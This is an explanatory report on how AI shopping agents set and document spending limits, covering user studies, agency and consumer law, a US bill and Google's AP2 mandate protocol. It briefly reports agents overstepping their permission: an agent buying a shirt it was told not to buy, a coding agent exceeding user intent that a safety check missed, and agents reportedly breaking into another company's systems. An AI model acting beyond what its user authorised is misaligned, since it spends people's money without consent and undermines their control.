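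The AI models in the study treated the ceiling as both a limit and permission to spend up to it. Under neutral or permissive instructions, the 16 models bought in 91 to 99 percent of otherwise favorable cases, whether the price was 12 or 90 percent of the ceiling. They almost never bought at 20 percent above the ceiling. If an agent inferred a $120 ceiling from Ana's midnight purchase and behaved the same way, it would probably accept $110 as readily as a much lower price.

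Asking only about exceptions uses Ana's history more cautiously. Her afternoon purchases go up to $70, so the agent would buy at $65 and ask at $75 or $110. She would first have to approve this, because her past purchases don't authorize new ones. The agent would also need to classify her purchases as calm or impulsive. It would ask an unnecessary question if it mistook an afternoon purchase for an impulsive one, but if it mistook the midnight purchase for a calm one, it would stop asking about anything up to $120. Purchases it is unsure about should therefore not raise the threshold.

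Price can't be the only reason for an agent to ask the user, as the second snowboard showed. Participants in Shimizu and colleagues' study also became more cautious when a sale was final or when the product information didn't resolve the shopper's main concern. An agent could ask in those cases, and whenever the user already owns the same thing.

### Do the rejected plans support asking about limits?

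Claude Code users rejected plans 13 times as often as they rejected individual actions. This doesn't necessarily mean that people think harder about general questions, or that an agent should ask about limits instead of transactions.

But rejecting a plan doesn't mean the same thing as rejecting a command. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a guide to Claude Code's settings, users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then saying what to change. So some of the 39 percent may be people adding a request or changing their minds. Plans may also contain more to object to than single commands do. Anthropic hasn't reported a test in which it hid a clearly bad step in a plan, so we don't know whether people would catch more than 13.6 percent of such steps.

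A plan is also more concrete than a limit, because it covers one task the user has in mind, while a limit applies to purchases she hasn't thought of yet. The participants who chose "ask" in Yan's study may have been reluctant to decide in advance on cases they couldn't foresee. The closest equivalent for Ana would be a shopping plan: "I'll compare these three models, pay no more than $80, and buy only if you can return them." She could correct the model, the price or the conditions before the agent contacted any sellers.

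Some evidence supports asking at that stage. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks during a long task by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find mistakes and redo work later. In a test with 48 people, 81 percent preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 percent less time. The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, which fits errors like a wrong item in a shopping cart better than errors like a price that is $10 too high.

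The plan data therefore gives some support to asking early about something specific, and less to asking once for a general spending limit and never returning to it. A final check can still be useful if the deal departs from the plan, such as when the seller offers a different model.

### Approvals are behavior too

An agent might reduce its questions by learning from the answers. If Ana approves headphones at $85, $95 and $105, it could infer that she no longer needs to be asked below $105. But an approval can reflect fatigue as easily as a preference. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Most of the coding testers approved dangerous commands, and an agent that learned from those approvals would have wrongly inferred that they wanted the commands run.

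Automated checks have trouble with this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. So the 89 percent detection rate for dangerous commands is weak evidence of how well a program would recognize a purchase Ana hasn't authorized.

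Deliberate answers are a better basis for predicting what a person would allow. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's own judgments about when an agent could buy automatically. With 30 to 40 judgments, it typically predicted 79 percent of the person's other answers correctly. But people allowed automatic purchases in only a quarter of the fashion cases, so an agent that never bought anything would often have been right. When versions of the model selected an automatic purchase, it would have gone beyond the person's permission about 36 percent of the time.

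### When people help design the agent

If quick approvals are unreliable, a longer conversation might produce limits that people endorse. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this for home energy with 12 people in the UK. An AI model used a survey of each person's values, personality and household to write a description of them. In an online interview, each participant corrected their description, answered test questions and compared their answers with those of an agent using the description. When the answers differed significantly, the researcher updated the description and ran the test again.

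Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then compared participants' answers to new questions with the answers their agents had given separately. Some agents took the same side as their participant throughout, while others almost never did. Participants were sometimes neutral, but the agents always took a side, and they gave strong answers more often. Where an agent and its participant took opposite sides on a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent always supported the plan and the participant opposed it.

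Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". The participants had seen their agents only on test questions, where they could correct a bad answer, and they didn't see the later comparison. They may also have been proud of something they helped make, or have mistaken flattering general statements for descriptions specific to them.

The study was too small to show how common this is. It also had no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to design it, so participation may not have caused the trust. Views on unfamiliar energy policies can also change from day to day, so the agent may not have caused some of the mismatches.

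Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds, which isn't always overtrust. One man had opposed automated control of appliances, then realized after reading his agent's answer that he objected only to control by other people. The answer may have helped him understand his own preference better. But an agent that suggests $95 to Ana could also persuade her that $95 had always been her limit.

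It can reduce this risk by asking for her number before showing its own, and by testing itself on purchases they haven't discussed. It should repeat the test when she asks for a new kind of product. Only one participant judged all of Shimizu and colleagues' cases. A model trained on clothing or hotels predicted at least 83 percent of that participant's answers about the same kind of purchase, but only about 32 percent of the answers about the other kind.

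## Agency law and the European Law Institute's model rules: when an unapproved deal binds the user

People have bought and sold things through other people for centuries, so courts have had to decide when someone owes money on a deal she never approved. Suppose Ana asks her friend Ben to buy her some headphones, and he agrees to pay $110 without calling her first. Whether she owes the seller $110 depends on what she told Ben, what she led the seller to believe, and what she does when she finds out. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the rules that American judges have developed for such cases, and courts often follow it even though it isn't a statute.

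### What a human agent may infer

In law, the principal is the person an agent acts for. An agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated to him that she wants him to do so. She can communicate through conduct as well as words. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's comment that an agent must interpret the principal's language or "assess the principal's conduct" and reasonably infer what she wants done.

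Actual authority can be express or implied. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an agent who agrees to drive a package across the country. He has express authority to deliver it and implied authority to buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, because he can't make the trip without it. If Ana tells Ben to buy her some headphones and doesn't mention a price, he probably has implied authority to pay an ordinary one.

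Implied authority doesn't cover everything a seller might attach to a deal. Open Casebook describes a case in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with his client's hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to sign it. Similarly, if Ana tells an agent to buy headphones for up to $80, the agent can't sign her up for a $5-a-month warranty just because the headphones cost $75.

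An agent can be wrong about what the principal wants and still have authority to act. If Ana tells Ben to pay "whatever's reasonable" and he reasonably thinks that includes $110, he has authority to pay it, even though her endorsed limit is $80. But if she never asked him to buy anything, he has no authority to pay $78, even if he is sure she would be pleased. This is consistent with the autonomy argument that a correct prediction can't replace permission. The law doesn't require Ana to confirm every limit, though Kolt notes that an agent must sometimes ask for clarification.

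### Do past purchases count?

Under the Restatement, a principal creates actual authority by communicating with the agent. Ana communicated nothing to Ben or to an AI agent when she made her midnight purchase, so the purchase alone can't create authority. She would give Ben actual authority if she sent him the receipt and wrote "same again, please".

Past purchases can still help an agent interpret an instruction. Under the Restatement, an agent should read the principal's words in light of the circumstances he knows about and his duty to act loyally for her benefit. Suppose Ana asks Ben, who knows what she has paid before, for another pair "at the usual price". A reasonable person would probably take this to mean about $70. Reading it as $120 would be hard to reconcile with loyalty, because that is the most expensive interpretation for Ana. If Ben knows she means $80, he has to follow her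 meaning.

An AI agent with access to Ana's browsing history also has a record of her afternoon refusals. If courts applied the same test to software, that record would make the $120 reading even harder to defend. But her history would matter less if she told the agent to buy a particular $110 pair, because that instruction leaves little to interpret.

Ana's behavior toward the agent is better evidence of permission. According to Trans-Lex, a collection of principles of international commercial law, implied authority can come from conduct showing that the principal intended to grant it. If Ben has twice bought headphones for Ana at about $100, and she thanked him and paid him back both times, he has some reason to think he can do it again. Tapping "OK" on two notifications would be weaker evidence, since people often approve messages without reading them.

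The Restatement gives an agent more freedom to infer that authority has ended than that it exists. Actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Ben knows that Ana has lost her job since approving a $100 limit, and should realize that she no longer wants to spend the money, he has lost his authority even though she never canceled it. Applying this rule to AI agents would give a legal basis for letting them infer a tighter limit but not a looser one. It would also give them a legal reason to pause, since an agent that ignored clear evidence of a change would be acting without authority.

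### When the seller can hold Ana to the price anyway

The seller usually can't know what Ana told Ben in private, so the law also recognizes apparent authority. This exists when the seller reasonably believes the agent is authorized and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did.

Suppose Ana tells a shop that Ben buys her electronics, then privately tells him not to spend more than $80. If he agrees to pay $110, she owes the shop that amount because it had no reason to suspect he was breaking her instructions, though she may have a claim against Ben. If the shop had only Ben's word that Ana lets him spend $120, she wouldn't owe the $110, because the shop's belief in his authority wouldn't come from anything she said or did.

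Ana might give an AI agent apparent authority by connecting it to her shop account and saving a card there. A message from the agent that it has a $120 budget shouldn't be enough to create that authority. Having the agent hide that it is buying for someone else won't necessarily protect her either. Under the Restatement, a hidden principal can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than the seller would reasonably have assumed if the seller had known about the principal.

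Sellers would have less need to assume that an agent has authority if they could check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that businesses compare an agent's request with the customer's mandate and either refuse anything she didn't authorize or refer it to her. Signed payment records could help. But a seller that can see Ana's $80 limit knows it can ask for $80, so it would be better to let the seller check only whether she has authorized the agreed price.

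Even if Ben had no authority at all, Ana can ratify the deal by accepting it afterward. In *Ratification*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, explains that the principal agrees to be bound by an agent's earlier unauthorized act, with the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start. Ana could ratify the $110 purchase by telling the seller she will pay, or by keeping and using the headphones once she knows the price. She generally needs to know the important facts, so she wouldn't ratify the price by wearing headphones she thought had cost $70.

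Ratification resembles endorsement because in both the person considers a purchase and accepts it. But keeping an item is weak evidence of approval, so a court that treated Ana's delay in returning the headphones as consent could hold her to a purchase she doesn't endorse.

The law also limits whose acts a person can ratify. The American Law Institute reports on a case in which a marketing company sent an unlawful text message and the plaintiff argued that five other companies had ratified it. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument because the sender was not their agent and hadn't claimed to be.

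### The dispute over software

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Kleinberger (2011), an agency law textbook, states that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to work under the principal's control, while software doesn't agree to anything.

A human agent who wrongly claims to have authority generally has to compensate the seller, and one who disobeys instructions may have to compensate the principal. Software has no money, so Ana would have to claim against the company that supplied it, whose terms may limit what she can recover.

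Courts and tribunals have already faced related arguments. In a Canadian case discussed by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the company's website. In a Singapore case about trades made by software, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine wanted the court to attribute a program's knowledge to the person using it. The court looked instead at what the programmer had known.

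Treating software as a tool could leave users bound by a machine's decisions, although it may seem to protect them. If Ana types "accepted" on her phone, nobody asks whether the phone had authority to send the message. If an AI agent is also a tool, its "accepted" may count as hers, even if it broke a limit she had set. She would then need some other rule to get out of the purchase.

Agency law can still be useful without applying directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats it as a specification of "harms to avoid and goals to meet", and argues that applying it to software isn't the best way to understand or manage AI agents. A developer can build an agent that stays within its instructions, asks when they are unclear and stops when the user withdraws permission, without anyone deciding that the agent is a legal person. Kolt also uses agency law to identify problems with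 AI agents, but doubts that its usual remedies will work on software that acts very quickly and is hard to interpret.

### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, published in May 2025, are among the most detailed legal proposals on software that buys things for consumers. The Institute is an independent nonprofit that recommends legal reforms. Its model rules are binding only if a legislature adopts them or the parties write them into a contract.

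The rules distinguish Ana's contract with the company that supplies her assistant from her contract with the shop that sells her the headphones. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes how the rules deal with each.

Article 6 covers the user's control over the assistant. According to the Institute's summary, suppliers must implement "either a confirmation or objection model", or else let consumers "opt out entirely". Under the confirmation model, the assistant asks Ana whether to pay $110 and pays only if she agrees. Under the objection model, it tells her that it will pay $110 and goes ahead unless she stops it. The summary leaves unclear whether opting out means refusing automated purchases or doing without these checks. Without the checks, the assistant could pay $110 without telling her first.

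The objection model would let an assistant bind Ana to an inferred limit she never approved, as long as she had a chance to object. Her silence could mean she agrees, or that she was asleep or missed the message. A notice sent at midnight that expires after an hour gives her far less control than one that stays open until after breakfast.

The two models also lead to different mistakes when a user doesn't read all her messages. Suppose an assistant proposes 20 purchases a year, of which Ana would endorse 16 and reject four. She reads half of the messages in each group and always answers those correctly. Under the objection model, the assistant makes two purchases she would have rejected, and if each costs her $30, she loses $60. Under the confirmation model, it makes no unwanted purchases but misses eight good ones, and if each was worth $10 to her, she loses $80. The objection model costs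 her slightly less on these invented figures, but the assistant spends her money twice without her agreement. If each unwanted purchase cost her $50, the objection model would also cost her more.

If the assistant completes a purchase, its acts count as the consumer's by default. Article 22 makes an exception when the assistant's behavior departs from reasonable expectations. The Institute describes this exception as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach.

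If Ana sets an $80 limit and the assistant pays $110, she has a good argument that it overreached. If she never set a limit and it inferred $120, whether it overreached depends on what she could reasonably have expected. If the supplier had clearly told her that the assistant uses the highest price she has ever paid as her limit, a $110 purchase is roughly what she should have expected, even though she doesn't endorse it. If the supplier had promised to follow her "normal spending", she could argue that one midnight sale wasn't normal. Article 22 therefore wouldn't protect her from every inferred limit she disagrees with.

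Busch (2026), who helped draft the rules, explains in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that Article 12 also requires suppliers to disclose conflicts of interest. Ana would then know if the supplier earns a commission on what she buys. The Restatement is stricter with human agents. Ben couldn't take a payment from the seller unless Ana agreed after learning the important facts, and her agreement would have to cover a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction.

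At the Institute's June 2025 webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether the rules really treat assistants as tools, since the rules give assistants several features of agents. She also worried about fairness to sellers when an assistant behaves unpredictably. If Ana can disown a $110 purchase, the shop bears the cost of a mistake it couldn't have seen. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned at the same event that some provisions might impose obligations rigid enough to hold back innovation.

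### What counts as an unexpected purchase

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Countries can enact it in full or with changes, and it has no force where they don't. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

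Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to decide whose act an automated purchase is. If they haven't, the purchase is the act of the person who used the system for that purpose. Ana used the agent to buy headphones, so the acceptance at $110 would almost certainly be hers. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this.

Article 8 is optional for countries that adopt the law. It prevents the seller from relying on an automated act if two conditions hold:

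- The buyer could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it.

Suppose Ana set an $80 limit and a malfunction made her agent pay $110. She may meet the first condition but not the second, because $110 is an ordinary price and the sale would look normal to the shop. If the agent had agreed to pay $1,100 for the same pair, the seller should have noticed. Article 8 therefore protects users better against absurd purchases than against those moderately over their limit. The European Law Institute's exception, as the Institute summarizes it, depends on reasonable expectations and has no separate test of what the seller knew, so it could help Ana where Article 8 wouldn't.

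The UNCITRAL law doesn't override consumer protection rules and isn't meant to displace the law of agency. It also doesn't stop Ana from making a claim against the company that supplied the agent, so she might owe the shop $110 and still recover her loss from that company.

The phrase "unexpected outcome" has no settled meaning. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers three definitions that companies could write into their contracts. It is a working draft that the Institute hasn't approved, and it covers deals between businesses, but the definitions show how much depends on whether Ana set the limit herself.

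| An outcome is unexpected if | Ana set $80 and the agent paid $110 | Ana set no limit and the agent paid $110 |
|---|---|---|
| It falls outside the limits in the contract with the seller | Only if that contract includes her limit | No, unless that contract includes a lower limit |
| The parties couldn't reasonably have expected it from such a system | Probably | Probably not, if she knew how the agent infers limits |
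| It departs from the limits or aims the user set | Yes | No, unless it conflicts with another aim she set |

Under the last definition, if Ana sets no limit and the agent invents a $120 ceiling, paying $110 can't count as departing from her limit. Stating a limit would let her cite it when a purchase goes wrong.

### The US rules on electronic agents

According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), 49 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 law that covers automated contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can act without a person reviewing each step. Despite the name, the official commentary treats such a program as a tool of the person using it.

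Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. Ana therefore can't escape the $110 purchase just by showing that she never saw it. The act doesn't settle whether she authorized an inferred limit, so a court would have to look to other contract law for that.

The act does let people undo certain errors. Suppose Ana orders from a shop's automated website and types 11 pairs instead of one. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake, she can cancel its effect. She must notify the shop promptly when she discovers the error, say she didn't intend to be bound, and follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods. She also can't have used or benefited from them.

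This rule fits Ana's $110 purchase poorly because it covers errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Ana didn't type anything into the shop's website, and the mistake came from her own agent's estimate. Even if she had mistyped an $80 limit as $800, she would have made that error with her own agent. She would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less helpful to a buyer when the seller had no reason to notice anything wrong.

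### Sending the headphones back

Ana can avoid much of this argument if she has a right to return the goods, because she wouldn't have to prove that the agent made a mistake. The European Union's *Consumer Rights Directive (CRD)* generally lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase from a business within 14 days, without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery. US federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases.

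If Ana lived in the EU, she could send the headphones back because $110 was too much. The shop would refund the price and standard delivery, though she would normally pay to return them. If the return cost $8, the agent's mistake would cost her $8 instead of the $30 she had paid over her limit. She could also lose part of the refund if she had used the headphones more than was necessary to test them.

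The right to withdraw doesn't apply to every purchase. The main exclusions include:

- goods that the seller makes to the buyer's specifications or personalizes
- food and other goods that spoil quickly
- goods sealed for health or hygiene reasons, once the buyer has opened them
- sealed recordings and software, once the buyer has opened them
- hotel stays, car rentals, catering and leisure activities for a particular date
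- downloads and streaming, once they have started with the buyer's express consent and acknowledgment that the right will end
- services that the business has fully performed, under similar conditions
- purchases at public auctions
- goods and services whose price depends on financial markets

Passenger transport has its own rules, so an airline ticket doesn't come with this right either. A bicycle that Ana buys from a private seller doesn't carry it, because the directive covers purchases from businesses. An agent should therefore be more hesitant to rely on an inferred limit when buying a flight or a concert ticket than when buying headphones at the same price.

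Even when the right applies, Ana has to use it in time. If she is on vacation when the headphones arrive, the 14 days may pass before she opens the box. Her agent could warn her about the deadline and send the withdrawal notice if she told it to. The directive now requires many online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. Busch notes that an agent using a direct software connection may never see that function, and raises the possibility of a "withdrawal API", which would let the agent send the request directly.

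Withdrawal also costs sellers money, because they have to process the return. If agents bought freely because users could always send things back, sellers would pay for the agents' poor estimates and might raise their prices.

EU law may also protect Ana before the purchase. For online orders, the directive requires a shop to make sure the consumer explicitly acknowledges an obligation to pay, usually by pressing a clearly labeled button. If the shop doesn't comply, the order doesn't bind the consumer. Busch considers it unclear whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgment or the human has to confirm separately. If courts required the human to confirm, the shop couldn't hold Ana to a $110 order that only her agent had acknowledged, even if the agent had estimated her limit correctly.

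### Bills and proposals in late 2026

US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), he linked it to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He had released a discussion draft on June 29, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role.

The draft would let people choose "custodial user agents" to deal with large online platforms. According to Tech Policy Press, it would apply to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers and require them to provide an interface for these agents. A user would have to authorize the agent expressly, and the agent would have to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the agent would have to act in the user's best interests.

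A summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) describes further duties. An agent would have to take the care expected of someone in a similar position, record its actions in real time and give the user those records. It couldn't pass its authority to another agent without express, specific and revocable consent. A company couldn't use its terms of service to avoid these duties, and the Federal Trade Commission could remove repeat offenders from its register of providers.

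These requirements would make it harder for a company to defend an agent that spent Ana's money without clear permission. But they don't necessarily require her to approve each price. She might expressly authorize an agent to buy electronics at a price it estimates from her history, and the agent could document that permission and let her cancel it at any time. An agent that recorded its own $120 estimate without such permission would have documented a limit that Ana hadn't authorized. Because the duties concern agents, their providers and platforms, contract and agency law would probably still determine whether she owed a shop $110.

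S. 5051 has been introduced but isn't law. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to introduce it again.

The EU is planning a reform of consumer law called the Digital Fairness Act. The European Commission had scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and in July Busch still described the act as forthcoming. A Commission proposal doesn't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a law, so the act gives Ana no protection in December 2026. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report from a Brussels research center, recommends that the act focus on filling gaps and simplifying the existing rules.

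Busch finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller should pay when an agent exceeds a spending limit. There is also a gap in the rules against manipulative website design, which lawmakers wrote to protect humans. Busch suggests that AI agents may be less sensitive than people to countdown clocks, though the evidence is inconclusive. But if an agent learned Ana's $120 limit from purchases she made under a countdown clock, that clock could still raise what she pays on a website without one.

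## Google's Agent Payments Protocol: what a signed mandate proves

When Ana clicks "buy" on a shop's website, the shop and her bank can treat the click as her approval. When an agent buys for her, they need other evidence that she agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides that evidence through mandates, which are digital records of what a user has authorized an agent to do. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which lets agents buy while the user is away.

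A mandate carries a digital signature, a code computed from the mandate's text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key's holder signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show how a number such as $120 got into the text.

### What the mandates contain

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either kind is open while it only sets conditions for a future purchase, and closed once it identifies a specific purchase.

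| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | The shop's signed checkout, with the items and total |
| Payment mandate | Price range, allowed shops and payment methods, dates, total budget for repeat purchases | Exact amount, shop and payment method |

Any of them can also have an expiry time. In the documentation's sample, the agent may buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200. The open mandates expire after an hour, and the agent closes them at $199 within 20 seconds.

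### Buying with the user present or absent

If Ana is at her phone when the agent finds the headphones, she approves the specific purchase. The agent fills a cart, and the shop replies with a signed checkout. The agent drafts both closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must be run by ordinary code, not a language model. The screen shows Ana the headphones and the $110 price, she confirms with a check such as a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs the mandates. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart, its payment processor checks the payment mandate, and both return signed receipts.

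An inferred ceiling of $120 could still make the agent bargain less hard on this purchase. But the mandate contains the real price, and Ana can turn it down.

If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she approves conditions instead:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with the product, the shops, the price ceiling and the expiry time.
2. The trusted surface shows them to Ana. She confirms, and the software signs them. They include the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
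3. Ana leaves. The agent finds an offer and gets a signed checkout from the shop.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that offer and signs them with its own key.
5. The company that holds her card details checks that the price is within the range, and the shop checks the product and the list of allowed shops. If a condition fails, they refuse.

Ordinary code performs the checks in the last step, so a seller that persuades the agent to pay $130 still can't exceed a $120 ceiling. The payment companies receive the ceiling only after the seller has set its price, so the seller can't use it to bargain over this purchase. A seller that processes its own payments could see the ceiling, though, and use it next time.

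An inferred limit can enter the mandate at the first step, because the agent drafts the text that becomes proof of the user's intent. One of the protocol's principles, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", is that payments should rest on that proof and not on a language model's interpretation. But AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the technical specification, does not define how the agent works out what the user wants. An agent may therefore base the limit on past purchases, and the mandate has no field to record that it did.

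The protocol lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key, rather than Ana's, after she confirms on its screen. The sample open mandates use this kind of key. The signature then proves that the company vouches for her approval, which is weaker evidence if her dispute is with that company.

### Ana's mandate with $120 filled in

Suppose Ana tells her agent on Monday afternoon, "Get me another pair of my usual headphones this week if you find a good price." The agent drafts these conditions:

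| Condition | What the agent wrote | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One pair of her usual headphones | Her request |
| Shops | Three shops | Her past orders |
| Highest price | $120 | The most she has ever paid |
| Expiry | Sunday evening | Her request |

The mandates contain the first two columns but not the third. Ana sees the right headphones on the screen and touches the fingerprint sensor. On Wednesday one of the three shops offers them for $110. Every check succeeds, and the agent buys them. If the agent had written $80 in the mandate, the company that holds her card details would have refused the payment, because the protocol enforces whichever number is in the mandate.

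According to the specification, mandates and receipts that pass all the checks can serve as evidence of what the user "saw". They show that the screen displayed $120 and that someone confirmed with Ana's fingerprint. The record would be the same whether she read the number and agreed to it or looked only at the product name. The second possibility is plausible, since most of Anthropic's coding testers approved plainly dangerous commands. Even if she did read the number, she might reject it later.

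Ana's signature still turns the agent's $120 estimate into formal permission to spend that much. The shop has no reason to suspect that the figure was a guess, and under the usual rules on automated contracts the purchase would probably count as hers. But if the purpose of asking Ana was to let her decide how much to spend, it wasn't achieved, because she never noticed the number.

The expiry time can make this better or worse. The specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, which keeps an old limit from staying in force after Ana's income changes. But if she signs at midnight and the mandate lasts an hour, the agent has to buy by 1 a.m., which leaves her little time to reconsider. A mandate that lasts until Sunday gives her more time, provided she can find and cancel it. The documentation recommends that agents let users manage their active mandates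 but doesn't require it.

### Making the inferred number visible

The simplest improvement would be to label the figure on the screen, as in "Highest price: $120 (our estimate)". If the mandate stored the label too, it would be evidence in a dispute that the number came from the agent and that the company had disclosed this. FIDO Alliance working groups are developing standards from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard, so they could add a field for the label. But Ana may ignore the label, especially if it appears beside half the conditions.

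She would have more reason to object if the screen also showed the purchases behind the estimate, including the midnight sale. The agent needn't put this history in the mandate, where payment companies could read it. But it has to choose the purchases fairly, because an agent whose maker earns a commission could show the $120 order and leave out the rest.

If the app left the price ceiling blank, Ana would have to supply the number herself. The app should refuse to continue until she does, because conditions are optional in AP2 and a signed mandate with no price range or fixed amount sets no ceiling. She might still type $200 to get it over with, or $120 because it is late. Once she has signed, an $80 ceiling that she typed also looks the same as one the agent filled in, unless the mandate records who entered it. A blank field plus that record would be better evidence than a label alone,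 because typing a number takes at least some thought.

Ana could also approve a lower ceiling and ask the agent to check with her above it. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, such as "buy up to $70, and ask me between $70 and $120". A company that doesn't recognize a condition must treat it as failed. It can then return an "unresolved constraint" error, which allows the agent to ask Ana to approve the actual purchase. She would then decide about a real $110 offer instead of a hypothetical maximum. Until payment companies supported the new condition, though, the agent would have to ask her even about a $65 pair.

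### The shirt that the agent was told not to buy

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, examines a more blatant failure in *An AI agent spent your money* (Stuff, August 2026). A user asks an agent to look for a shirt under $30 and tells it not to buy one, but it places an order anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

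This can happen because the user may have given the agent access to the shopping account weeks earlier. The shop sees valid access and completes the sale, while the instruction not to buy stays with the agent's provider. Luitel sets five conditions for connecting an instruction to a charge:

- a link that others can verify between the user's account, the particular agent at that time, and the task
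- limits specific to that task
- a way to match the records of every company involved
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration

To match the records, Luitel suggests attaching a random reference number to every request and keeping it in each company's files. The number points to a signed authorization with the limits the user approved, but doesn't itself give the agent any authority. For the shirt, those limits might allow the agent to search for 15 minutes and buy nothing. The shop would check them at checkout and block the order.

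AP2 meets some of these conditions. A shop that required AP2 mandates would have refused the shirt order, because the agent had no mandate to buy. But Luitel points out that the protocol doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The AI AGENT Act wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies either. The US standards agency NIST is working on agent identity, but its proposed first effort covers agents inside organizations, not consumers' agents that deal with outside shops.

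Ana's $110 purchase could meet all five conditions. The records would connect her account with the agent and the task. The $120 limit would be specific to that task, and the purchase would pass the check before payment. Her agent followed a mandate she had signed, unlike the shirt buyer's agent, which broke an instruction.

Luitel also proposes that the provider keep the user's original request alongside the structured limits, so that investigators could compare them if the translation was wrong. This would help Ana more, because she asked for "a good price" and never mentioned $120. The comparison wouldn't prove that she failed to notice the number on the screen, but it would show that the number didn't come from her request.

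### What the banks want on record

In September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a report on shopping agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks warned that the technology was advancing faster than consumer protections. Customers worry that an agent may "buy the wrong thing or spend too much", and aren't sure who would protect them if it did. The banks also warned that agents could steer users toward payment methods with weaker protection. They want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction and to be more open about how agents make decisions.

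Customers have reason to be unsure. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the law presumes an electronic transfer from a US consumer account is authorized once the consumer has given an agent payment credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. Card networks offer more protection against unauthorized charges. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the card-issuing bank generally reimburses the customer first and can then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant can prove the charge was properly authorized.

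A signed mandate could give the merchant that proof. This is fair to a shop that sold headphones at an ordinary price. But the same record that protects Ana if an agent ignores her limit could count against her if the agent wrote the limit. Her remaining complaint would be against the company that provided the agent.

American Express has promised to cover agents' mistakes. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* reports that customers will be able to set rules in its app, such as buying a product if it costs less than $300. It is less clear whether a $120 estimate that Ana had signed would count as a mistake.

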